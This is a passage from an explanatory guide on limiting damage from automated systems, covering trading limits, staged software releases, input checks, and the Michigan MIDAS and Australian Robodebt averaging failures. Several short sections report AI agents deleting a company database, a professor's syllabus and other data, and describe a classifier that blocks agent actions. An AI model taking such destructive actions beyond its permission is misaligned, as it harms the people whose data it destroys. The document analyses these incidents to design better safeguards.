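The rule leaves the size of the thresholds to each firm. In 2014 guidance, SEC staff called this a matter of "reasonable business judgment", according to a summary on Mondaq. A firm can therefore set a threshold too high to protect it. *Market Access Rule*, published by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists this among the failings FINRA has found. Some firms exempted certain types of order from their price controls. Others raised a limit for the day without making sure it later returned to its old value, or relied on several separate systems without considering the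 total across them. FINRA recommends testing whether the blocks trigger and reviewing any automatic process that returns temporary limits to their old values.

Knight had reviewed its own controls before the accident and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The reviewers largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but they did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

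The agency could set a similar limit on repayment decisions. It issues about 1,900 a week, so it might halt the program if it reaches 2,500 in a week. A fault that doubled the output would trigger the halt on the fourth working day. The limit would cap the damage, but a fault that made the usual 1,900 decisions wrong would never trigger it, because the limit depends only on the number of decisions. The agency could also halt the program when it reaches a daily limit or when an unusual share of files leads to a demand.

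A system can stop an AI agent after repeated blocked actions. Claude Code's auto mode does so after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, then asks the user what to do, or ends the session if no user is present. Stopping at the first block would be impractical because the classifier that blocks actions sometimes blocks harmless ones. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent taking only harmless actions would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions on average.

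### How widely a change spreads: CrowdStrike

Staged release means sending a change to a small group first and widening the group only if nothing goes wrong. The security company CrowdStrike did not do this with an update on 19 July 2024. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed and kept restarting, disrupting hospitals and airlines, among other services.

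CrowdStrike's software looks for attacks using rules that the company sends to customers' computers as data files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the crashes happened because one type of rule was defined with 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the tests and the early rules had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to look for the missing value. One of the new rules in July required a specific value there, so the software tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, and the whole computer crashed.

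An automatic validator had approved the file because it relied on a definition that wrongly stated that the software would supply 21 values. The same error had led to the faulty file, so this was a common-cause failure. Running the new file on a test computer would have been a better check, because the computer would have crashed. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule before release. Previously, it had stress-tested the type of rule once and then relied on the validator.

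Four earlier rules of the same type had also worked normally in March and April. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024) cites this record and trust in the validator as grounds for the July release. But none of the earlier rules had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence of what would happen when a rule did.

CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. It waits between stages to collect data from the computers, and withdraws the update if problems appear. Customers can also choose when and where to receive updates. In July 2024, each affected computer crashed as soon as it handled the next event of the relevant kind, so even a small first group would probably have revealed the problem. If that group had contained 1% of the devices that crashed, 85,000 would have been affected. Testing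 the update on the company's own computers first might have prevented any customers from being affected.

Staged release works only if the early stages put the change to use and any harm appears before the next stage begins. Knight Capital installed its new code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the exchange's program did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages could not show how the servers would handle its orders.

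A benefits agency has a harder problem because a wrong demand does not crash anything. If most errors come to light through appeals that take three months, waiting a week between stages will reveal very little. For a faster signal, the agency could run the old and new versions on the same files, with only the old version's decisions taking effect, and stop the release if the two disagree more often than expected. This would not find errors that both versions make.

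### Whether its actions can be undone

The PocketOS deletion did so much damage partly because it took effect at once. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly did not. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that the delay would apply to both. The deletion had also made PocketOS's backups appear unavailable, so Railway now delays deleting backups too. It is reconsidering how it presents the different tokens to customers.

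Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through a newer service, which offers a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for projects the user selects. He claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. This is too strong, since an agent could still misuse a permitted tool, but the service does limit what a mistake can affect.

PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps off-site disaster copies whether or not a customer has arranged backups, and the data may have been restored from these.

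In two other cases, recovery depended on whether a copy survived. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that an agent deleted a University of Chicago law professor's lecture notes, which the professor recovered from Dropbox. A Swedish television production lost the finished edit of a whole season when its backup system failed. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that an AI agent's role in the loss is disputed, but the broadcaster confirmed the backup failure. A backup should be in a separate account whose credentials the system cannot read, and staff should regularly practise restoring from it.

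A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion helps only if the mistake is detected within that time. People will quickly notice a deletion that causes an outage, but they might not miss an archive until the end of the financial year. An automatic check can compare each day's list of stored volumes with the previous day's and suspend permanent deletion of anything still in use. Permanent deletion should also require a credential that the agent does not have, because otherwise the agent could bypass the delay.

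Data deletion seems to be a common form of damage by AI agents. The security company Cyera reviewed 7,246 public incident reports for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. The figures here come from a Russian news summary, РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Of 344 incidents at companies, 137 caused real damage, and 65 of those involved deleted data. Public reports are not a representative sample, and Cyera sells products that address the problem. Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. This assumes people would have refused to confirm them, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did not refuse.

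Reversing a change can also make matters worse. While Knight's router was sending unwanted orders, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they began sending unwanted orders like the eighth. Engineers should test rolling back to an earlier version before they need to do it.

### What the limits cost

A delay slows correct decisions along with wrong ones. If the agency holds each $500 demand for 30 days before collecting, about $4.1 million of its $50 million a year will be on hold at any time. At 5% interest, this costs about $205,000 a year, or roughly $2 per demand. That is a small cost if the hold lets claimants correct even a modest share of the 2,000 errors. Delaying security updates does much more harm, because computers remain exposed to a new attack until the update arrives.

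Safeguards that limit damage need continuing maintenance. Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because someone must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Someone must also review thresholds as the business changes. Staff who find a limit inconvenient may raise it or give a program broader access, which removes the protection without causing any visible fault.

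Limits also make systems less useful. An agent that cannot reach the live database cannot repair it in an emergency. A program that cannot refuse claims leaves every refusal to caseworkers, and refusals may be most of the work the agency wanted to automate. A designer can often recover some of the lost usefulness by splitting a task, so that the program prepares an action in full and a separate step, with its own limits, carries it out.

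### Decisions that cannot be undone

For many actions, reversal restores only part of what was lost.

| Action | What reversal can restore | Limit to apply beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Everything, if a separate copy survives | A delay before permanent deletion |
| Deducting wages | The money, but not a home lost in the meantime | Proof that the person received notice |
| Completing a trade | The original position, at whatever the market then charges | A cap on the total position |
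| Paying an outsider | Whatever the recipient returns or a court awards | A cap on payments |
| Disclosing private records | Very little, because others may have copied them | No access to records that the task does not need |
| Giving a medicine | Often nothing | A maximum dose |
| Refusing urgent help | Often nothing | Provisional approval |

Delaying a decision to check it can itself do harm when someone needs urgent help. If an agency holds an emergency payment for 30 days as a precaution, the applicant goes without that money for 30 days. The agency could instead pay a small sum immediately and check the rest of the claim afterwards, accepting that it will not recover some wrong payments.

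Some decisions cannot be safely reversed in time. A car that brakes too late or a pump that delivers a fatal dose does its damage before anyone can respond. The design has to stop such an error before the action takes effect. Limiting the amount of harm is not enough if a single action within the limit can kill.

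## Checking the information before the system decides

Input validation can prevent many wrong decisions. Before the program decides a case, separate checks test whether the information is good enough to support a decision, and they hold the case if it isn't. The designer must also choose what happens to held cases.

The agency that issues repayment demands could apply six checks to the records behind each one.

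| Check | Rule | Record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Format and units | Accept a wage only if it states the period it covers | "1,200", which could be weekly or monthly |
| Plausible range | Hold any wage far outside the normal range for the job | $48,000 for a cleaner's week, because someone left the decimal point out of $480.00 |
| Consistency between fields | Require an overpayment before accusing anyone of fraud | A fraud finding with an overpayment of $0 |
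| Source and age | Use an address only if the claimant confirmed it in the past year | An address from a claim six years ago |
| Observed or inferred | Accept a weekly wage only if a payslip or the employer gives it for that week | $300 a week, calculated by dividing a quarter's pay by 13 |
| Similarity to known cases | Hold types of case that the agency has not tested | The first claim from someone who lives on sales commission |

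The order of the checks matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, a patient may weigh 70 kilograms, which is 154 pounds. If a program reads 154 as kilograms, a range check will pass it, since some adults weigh that much. A dose based on that weight will then be more than twice what it should be. The program should reject a weight without a unit and never guess the unit.

The same fact can also arrive in different forms. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing clinical decision software before use, warns that hospitals and record systems often encode equivalent information differently, and that this alone can make a model's predictions unstable. Its measures include a "flip rate" for such changes. A change of format should not alter any decision, so the agency could rewrite a sample of files in each employer's format and count how many decisions change.

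Consistency checks can cause errors if they compare records that cover different periods. Northern Express (2025) describes a Michigan woman named Martin who had a part-time job while she collected unemployment benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income. The employer reported what she actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MIDAS, the state's fraud detection program, classified the discrepancy as fraud. She needed a year and a half to overturn the finding. Comparing the two-week totals would presumably have shown no discrepancy.

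An address can go out of date within a year, while a date of birth stays correct for life. Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that MIDAS issued findings on claims from as far back as 2007, and that the agency sent many of them to old addresses. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, even if they never received the decision. A rule that checked the age of each address would have held these cases until the agency found the claimant.

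The fifth check separates observed values from inferred ones. An observed value is something a person recorded directly, such as the pay on a payslip. An inferred value is something a program calculated from other data by making an assumption. The two look identical in the same database column, so each value needs a label that shows its origin. Anything the program calculates from an inferred value also needs to be labeled as inferred.

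### How averaged wages became fraud findings in Michigan

MIDAS cross-checked records and applied "income-spreading" rules, which produced many false accusations, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of an appeal court ruling. Suppose an employer reports that a claimant earned $3,900 in a 13-week quarter. She earned it all in the first six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Dividing the total by 13 gives $300 a week, so she appears to have hidden $300 of income in each week of her claim. The employer's total and her claim are both correct, but the weekly figure is false because it was calculated from the total instead of taken from a record of what she earned each week.

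The state later reviewed the findings that MIDAS made between October 2013 and August 2015. In 2016 it checked more than 20,000 that the program had made by itself, and Michigan Public's *State review* reports that 93% of those checked were wrong. The state then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the program had identified with some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. This is slightly above the 44% that Crootof and colleagues give, possibly because the review was only half finished.

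The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the reversals as percentages. The case counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Reason for reversal | Share | Cases | Check that might have stopped the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged a quarter's wages | 72% | 4,950 | Refuse inferred weekly wages |
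| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | 1,030 | None, because the information was not on file |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 | Check the file again before collecting money |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% | 340 | Require an overpayment before finding fraud |
| A hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% | 35 | Unclear |

A one-line rule that rejected averaged wages would therefore have stopped about 4,950 of the 6,872 findings that the agency reversed, a catch rate of 72% and a risk reduction factor of about 3.6. The other 1,920 or so would still have been made, and would have been at least a fifth of all the findings that remained.

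The rule would also have held some findings that were correct. The agency upheld 7,582 findings but did not say how many started from averaged wages, so nobody can calculate how often the rule would have held a correct finding. Many held cases might have stayed unresolved, because the agency found it hard to get weekly figures from employers.

After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency reversed every averaged case unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so some claimants whose cases were reversed may really have worked while claiming benefits. The figure of 4,950 therefore counts findings that lacked adequate evidence. That is still the right number for designing an input check, because the agency should not take money on a finding it cannot support. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*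 that lawyers for the accused found that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for the program's fraud claims. A program could avoid this by issuing a finding only when it can attach the observed records that support it.

The difference between 93% and 47.5% is weak evidence about the value of staff, because the state did not assign cases to the two groups at random. Averaging caused most of the reversals even where staff were involved, which is more informative. It suggests a common-cause failure, in which the averaged wage led both the program and the caseworker to the wrong decision. Kohl notes that federal guidance now prevents states from making such determinations without human review. That requirement does not by itself ensure that the reviewer sees the person's actual weekly wage instead of an average.

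### Robodebt: the same inference over a whole year

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used income averaging to recover overpaid benefits, in a scheme widely known as Robodebt. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview from the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). The department took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight, although by law benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight.

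Averaging over a year leaves even more room for error than averaging over a quarter. A student who earned $13,000 in one half of the year and nothing in the other would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who prepared a report for the commission, notes that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year does not match the tax year.

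The department had matched its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but it treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Staff examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to supply details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. The department avoided this work by requiring recipients to disprove the debt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) says the scheme invited people to rebut an inference and demanded repayment if they failed.

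Asking people to correct their own records can be a useful input check, but only if they receive the question and have the evidence to answer it. The department wrote to former recipients at addresses that were sometimes years old, and only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. It asked for details of earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed their income for the year, but nobody had warned them that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme, had debts based on averaged earnings.

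Other input checks would have helped. The Royal Commission found that failures to match employers' names led the system to count the same earnings twice. A consistency check could have held any case in which two employers had similar names and identical pay. A whistleblower also reported that the system counted income that it should have excluded, and that staff were not allowed to compare its results with evidence people had already supplied. The commission's account of these allegations appears in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

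In September 2019 Australia's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The department would have to show that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the period the employer had declared. This requirement would work as an input rule, because it permits an average only when observed data support the assumption behind it. Payslips for every fortnight would be enough evidence, but they would also make the average unnecessary.

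The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Government lawyers had questioned averaging in 2014, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agencies document the assumptions and data sources behind such measures. For an automated system, that document should list every value the program infers, so that whoever approves the system can object.

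### Recognising unfamiliar cases

A system may make far more errors on cases unlike those its builders used. Out-of-distribution detection looks for such cases. A simple version measures how much a new case differs from the most similar cases in a reference set, and holds it if the difference exceeds a limit. The designer can set the limit by choosing a false-block rate, which is the share of ordinary cases the check holds. For a 2% rate, the designer sets the limit so that 2% of ordinary cases exceed it.

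The check has to be separate from the model's own confidence, which systems usually use to decide when to abstain. AI models are often highly confident about unfamiliar inputs even when they are entirely wrong, according to *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical imaging. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that diagnostic software without such a check may produce a probability of disease even for an irrelevant image.

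Poor-quality inputs can cause the same problem even when they are the right type. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection* tested software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. The researchers made 126 scans of an artificial test object containing aneurysms, varying the radiation dose and the method of constructing the image. The software returned a result for every scan, and for nine of them (7.1%) it wrongly reported no aneurysm. If the scan settings caused the misses, a check on them might have held back some of those nine scans.

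Few publications report how often such checks block valid inputs in working systems. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes a tumour classifier with a deployed clinical interface and a two-stage input check. The researchers tested the check on 50 brain MRI scans and 50 other images, including X-rays and photographs. It was right 99% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 2%, which implies that it blocked all 50 of the other images and, by mistake, one valid scan.

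These results are weak evidence of how well the check would work in daily use. With one of 50 valid scans wrongly blocked, the true false-block rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 11%. The test was also easy, because a photograph looks nothing like a brain scan. The researchers left tests on brain CT scans and damaged MRI scans for future work.

Even a 2% false-block rate can stop far more valid inputs than bad ones when bad inputs are rare. If a hospital sends the classifier 10,000 images a year and ten are of the wrong type, the check would hold about 200 valid scans to stop those ten. That may be acceptable if a technician can release a valid scan in seconds, but not if each one waits until the next day.

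Scans from another hospital are harder to judge. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* gives the example of a model trained at one large cancer centre, which may fail at a community hospital because the scanners, procedures and patients differ. A detector that held every scan from the new hospital would be safe but useless. Some benchmarks described in *OpenMIBOOD* therefore count such scans as ones the system should handle. Before launch, the hospital could run a few hundred of its own past scans through both the detector and the classifier, and compare the classifier's answers with the known diagnoses.

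The repayment agency can do much of this without a statistical detector. It can list the types of claimant in its test cases, such as salaried, seasonal and self-employed workers, and hold claims from any type with too few test cases to give a reliable error rate. This works only if the file shows the claimant's type, which an annual income total does not, because it leaves out whether the person earned the money steadily.

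### What the checks cost and what they miss

Wrongly held cases add up across checks. If each of the six checks wrongly held 1% of sound cases, independently of the others, together they would hold nearly 6%, or about 5,700 of the agency's 98,000 correct decisions a year. The agency should count how many sound cases each check holds, and adjust or remove any check that holds many sound cases but catches few errors.

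Input checks cannot detect false data that look normal. Suppose an employer reports one worker's wages as another's. The amount is sensible, the date is recent, and the employer reported it for a particular week, so the record passes all six checks. An identity thief can also submit a claim that is complete and consistent. Detecting either problem requires a source that does not depend on the employer or applicant, such as bank records.

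A wrong rule can also turn correct data into a wrong decision. In MIDAS, choosing certain answers on a multiple-choice questionnaire led to a fraud finding against the claimant, according to Justia's summary of a later ruling, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The finding could be wrong even if the answers were genuine, recent and correctly recorded. Robodebt similarly added a 10% penalty to debts, on the assumption that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income.

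Averaging could count as either a bad input or a bad rule. An input check would stop it only if somebody already distrusted averages, and Michigan's agency used them routinely. People can find a wrong rule that nobody suspects by checking the system's decisions on cases whose correct answers they know.

According to the commission's findings in the Self Employed Australia extracts, Robodebt's 2015 pilot indicated that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, because they relied on averaging. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot.

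## Choosing between hard limits and warnings

Even when every record is correct, a system can produce an answer that makes no sense, such as a demand for $48,000 over a $480 overpayment. A bound on the output catches many such answers, whatever caused them. The designer can make the bound either a hard limit or a soft warning. A soft warning leaves the decision to the operator, so like any human review, it works only as well as the reviewer does. If nobody is watching the system, the warning is logged but doesn't stop the output.

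### Citigroup's trade of 2 May 2022

On a bank holiday morning, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's systems applied both hard limits and soft warnings to the order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees markets, and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks, later fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the chronology, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds details about the warnings and the firm's earlier problems.

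The trader was selling the shares in a European index together, as a basket. The order screen accepted either the basket's value in dollars or the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth about $7,684.

Before going on, the trader checked one figure, which looked right by accident. The screen should have multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 instead and displayed −58,000,000. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader did not check them.

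| Safeguard | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million per basket | Soft | The warning gave no value for the basket, and the trader overrode it |
| $50 million per order, and 30% of a share's average daily trading | Soft | The trader overrode hundreds of warnings with one click |
| $2 billion or 200 million shares per order | Hard | Stopped 58 of the 349 orders, worth $248 billion |
| Final confirmation showing about $196 billion | Soft | The trader clicked "OK" |
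| Checks in the execution system | Automatic suspension | Suspended 242 orders, worth $163 billion, after trading began |
| Alerts to monitoring staff | Information only | Nobody warned the trader |

A single pop-up at 08:56 listed all 711 messages about limits, 65 for hard limits and 646 for soft ones. It showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could override every soft warning without scrolling. The most important warning, about the whole basket, was at the bottom of the list. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" was the firm's term for the basket's total value.

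Traders were also used to dismissing this pop-up. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader told the firm that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. The firm's internal auditors had reported three months earlier that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft limits on this system.

The trader accepted the final confirmation, a short message that showed the total value of the remaining orders. That value was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. A clearer warning might have helped, but the trader's acceptance of this message is a reason to doubt it. Because this is a single case, it doesn't show how often such messages work.

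The hard limits worked as designed, but they capped each order when they should have capped the total. With a limit of $2 billion per order, a basket of 349 orders could reach $698 billion. The firm later cut the limit to $250 million, which would still allow the same basket to reach $87 billion. The American market access rule avoids this problem by limiting a broker's total position.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard limit on the whole basket since May 2013, which stood at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. According to the FCA, such a limit would have cancelled the entire order, as would a hard limit of 95% of a share's average daily trading. The London system applied this second limit to orders that went directly to an exchange, but not to those that went through a trading algorithm, as this one did. The firm tested one system at a time. Tests that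 followed an order from entry to exchange might have revealed that neither limit covered this route.

The algorithm limited the damage because it spread its sales over the day. The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after trading began, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and a broad European index had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. The mistake cost the firm $48 million.

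The trader eventually caught the error at 09:07, when a separate risk screen showed a negative position of $800 million, growing quickly, instead of the positive position of about $1.1 billion he or she expected. This screen showed the consequences of the order, which were much harder to mistake than a list of warnings. Meanwhile, the desk that should have acted on the system's alerts was calling colleagues and checking the news to find out why the market had fallen.

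### How often people override warnings

Hospitals have much more evidence than trading firms about how people respond to warnings, because doctors see warnings every time they order certain drugs or tests. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where staff on inpatient wards had to answer 53,106 pop-ups a month, which took about 71 hours in total, or roughly five seconds each. The review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

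An override rate, like an approval rate, does not show how many errors people miss, because many of these alerts are irrelevant to the patient. To find out, a hospital needs someone to judge a sample of the overrides.

Researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, in which people dismiss alerts because they see too many or most are irrelevant. However, in a review of systematic reviews, Ray and Wilson (2026) found that the criteria for identifying alert fatigue are poorly defined. A hospital that claims to have reduced alert fatigue should therefore state what it measured.

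Warnings still do some good. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderately strong evidence that computerised ordering with drug alerts reduces medication errors, but weaker evidence that it prevents harm from drugs. Studies of benefits and of unwanted effects mostly took place in different settings, so the net benefit was hard to estimate.

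### What changes when people cannot click through

In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) define a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action or allows it only if a third party overrides the alert. Four of the studies they reviewed compared hard stops with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, both kinds did better than no alert, but neither outperformed the other. According to TechTarget's summary of the review, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, no study compared the two for harm to patients. The comparisons therefore show that hard stops change what staff do more reliably, but not that they make patients safer.

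The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, has used both hard stops and warnings to keep doctors from ordering the same laboratory test twice. To get past a hard stop, the doctor has to telephone the laboratory and justify the second test. Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing duplicate testing*, found that the hard stop was effective 92.3% of the time, while a warning that doctors could bypass was effective 42.6% of the time. If every blocked test was unnecessary, those figures correspond to risk reduction factors of 13 and 1.7.

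The gap was wider in 2024. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* reports that the hard stop appeared 14,952 times and that doctors obtained an override code in 107 cases, or 0.7%. The soft warnings stopped about 15% of duplicate orders, and doctors have tended to dismiss a growing share of them. The hospital used the hard stops at its main campus and the soft warnings at community hospitals, so differences in staff and working habits may explain part of the gap.

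The hospital's claim that the hard stop is 99% successful is also too generous. It counts every test that a doctor did not phone about as unnecessary, but the record would look the same if the doctor had needed the result but had no time to call. Some alerts may also be repeats. Physician's Weekly reports that, in an earlier study of the programme, many doctors tried several times to bypass the hard stop before realising they couldn't, although the message told them to call.

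Soft warnings nevertheless prevented more tests than hard stops in 2024, about 20,000 against 15,000, because they appeared far more often. At 15% effectiveness, they must have appeared about 134,000 times. That success rate may be acceptable for a blood test, where each duplicate avoided saves about $7 and a missed one does little harm, but it would be a poor defence against an error that could bankrupt a firm or kill a patient.

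### A hard stop that delayed treatment

A randomised trial in Philadelphia showed that hard stops can have drawbacks. Between August 2006 and February 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues divided 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres into two groups. Clinicians in one group received a nearly hard stop when they ordered warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The other group followed standard practice.

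The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By this measure, 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) succeeded with the hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) under standard practice. But Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had received necessary treatment late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none of them came to harm.

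At the standard rate of 13.5%, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders. The hard stop therefore prevented about 85 more, or 21 for each treatment it delayed. Whether it did more good than harm depends on how often the combination causes serious bleeding and how dangerous the delays are. If one in 100 of the prevented combinations would have caused a serious bleed, the hard stop prevented about one bleed and delayed four treatments. The true frequency of delays is also uncertain because there were only four, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 5% of alerts.

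A designer could try to reduce the delays while keeping the hard stop. For example, the system could release the first dose immediately and block further doses until a pharmacist has spoken to the doctor. Whether that is safe depends on the drug, and a hospital would have to test it.

### Dose limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. Many pumps have a drug library, in which the hospital gives each drug a soft limit and a higher hard limit. If the hard limit for a drug is 20 milligrams an hour, a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0 can't start the infusion. The hospital needs separate limits for different wards, because a normal adult dose could kill a newborn. No dose limit can catch a wrong dose within the normal range, or the right dose of the wrong drug.

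The limits also apply only if the nurse selects the drug from the library. Pumps commonly let nurses enter a plain rate instead, for drugs not in the library or when there is no time to search it. Suppose a hard limit stops 90% of tenfold errors when nurses use the library, but they enter a quarter of all infusions as plain rates and make tenfold errors equally often with both methods. The overall catch rate is then 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%, and the risk reduction factor falls from 10 to about 3.

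A hospital that looks only at overrides will not notice this, because an infusion outside the library triggers no warning to override. It should use the pumps' logs to find out what share of infusions bypass the library, and on which wards. If one ward bypasses it far more often than the others, its library may lack drugs the ward needs.

### Setting the limit

To choose a limit, a designer needs to know which values are normal for correct decisions and which values errors produce. The exact limit matters little when the two ranges are far apart, as they were in Citigroup's case. Typing dollars into the units field multiplied the order by about 7,684, so a basket limit of $4 billion would have caught the same mistake for any intended basket above about $520,000.

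Usually the two sets of values overlap, and the designer has to balance two costs:

Total cost = (correct decisions blocked × cost of each) + (errors missed × cost of each)

The benefits agency from earlier examples sends 98,000 correct repayment demands a year and 2,000 wrong ones. Suppose 100 of the wrong ones are far too large because somebody left out a decimal point. A hard limit sends any demand above a set amount to a caseworker, who recalculates the amount from the original records. Each correct demand the limit blocks costs $40 in staff time and delay. Each inflated demand that reaches a claimant costs $1,500 in distress, appeals and corrections.

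| Hard limit | Correct demands blocked | Inflated demands missed | Cost of false blocks | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2,000 | 2 | $80,000 | $3,000 | $83,000 |
| $5,000 | 200 | 5 | $8,000 | $7,500 | $15,500 |
| $10,000 | 20 | 20 | $800 | $30,000 | $30,800 |
| $20,000 | 2 | 50 | $80 | $75,000 | $75,080 |

The best of these limits is $5,000. Lowering it from $10,000 to $5,000 catches 15 more errors, which saves $22,500, and blocks 180 more correct demands, which costs $7,200. Lowering it again to $2,000 catches only three more errors and blocks 1,800 more correct demands.

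The best limit depends on the costs as well as the amounts. If blocking a correct demand cost $500 instead of $40, the best limit would be $10,000. An agency that cannot agree on exact costs can repeat the calculation with low and high estimates, and may find that the same limit is best in each case.

A soft warning at $5,000 would do much worse. If staff stopped 15% of the inflated demands that triggered it, as with Cleveland Clinic's warnings, they would catch 14 of the 95, and the agency would send 86 in total. Those would cost $129,000 a year, even if dismissing a warning cost nothing.

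The largest legitimate values are rare, so past records may not include them. If a trading desk has had no legitimate basket above $4 billion in 1,000 trading days, the true rate could still be as high as three days in 1,000, or nearly one a year. The designer should ask staff which unusual but legitimate cases they expect, such as a large client moving its whole portfolio. For a few months before a new limit takes effect, the system can also record each case the limit would have blocked, so that staff can examine it.

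None of these limits would affect the other 1,900 wrong demands, which are for ordinary amounts.

### Exceptions and workarounds

Most hard limits need a way to handle legitimate exceptions. To get Cleveland Clinic's override code, a doctor has to call someone outside the ward and explain the case. The call takes enough effort to discourage routine overrides but still allows a necessary test. An exception should cover one action and then expire. The person who grants it should have information that the original operator lacked or overlooked. Otherwise, the second approval may repeat the first mistake, as happened when three people at Citibank approved the Revlon payment.

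A hard limit may be impractical if exceptions are common. In the pathology magazine *CAP Today*, Carpenter describes a hospital team that wanted to reduce daily orders for a type of blood count. The team rejected a hard stop because some patients had good reasons for the test, and chose a warning that doctors could click through.

People also work around limits that get in their way. In studies summarised by TechTarget, one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note, but recording did not improve, and doctors said they avoided the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the alert threshold. When a pain assessment was compulsory, many people took the quickest route through the form, even when this produced contradictory records.

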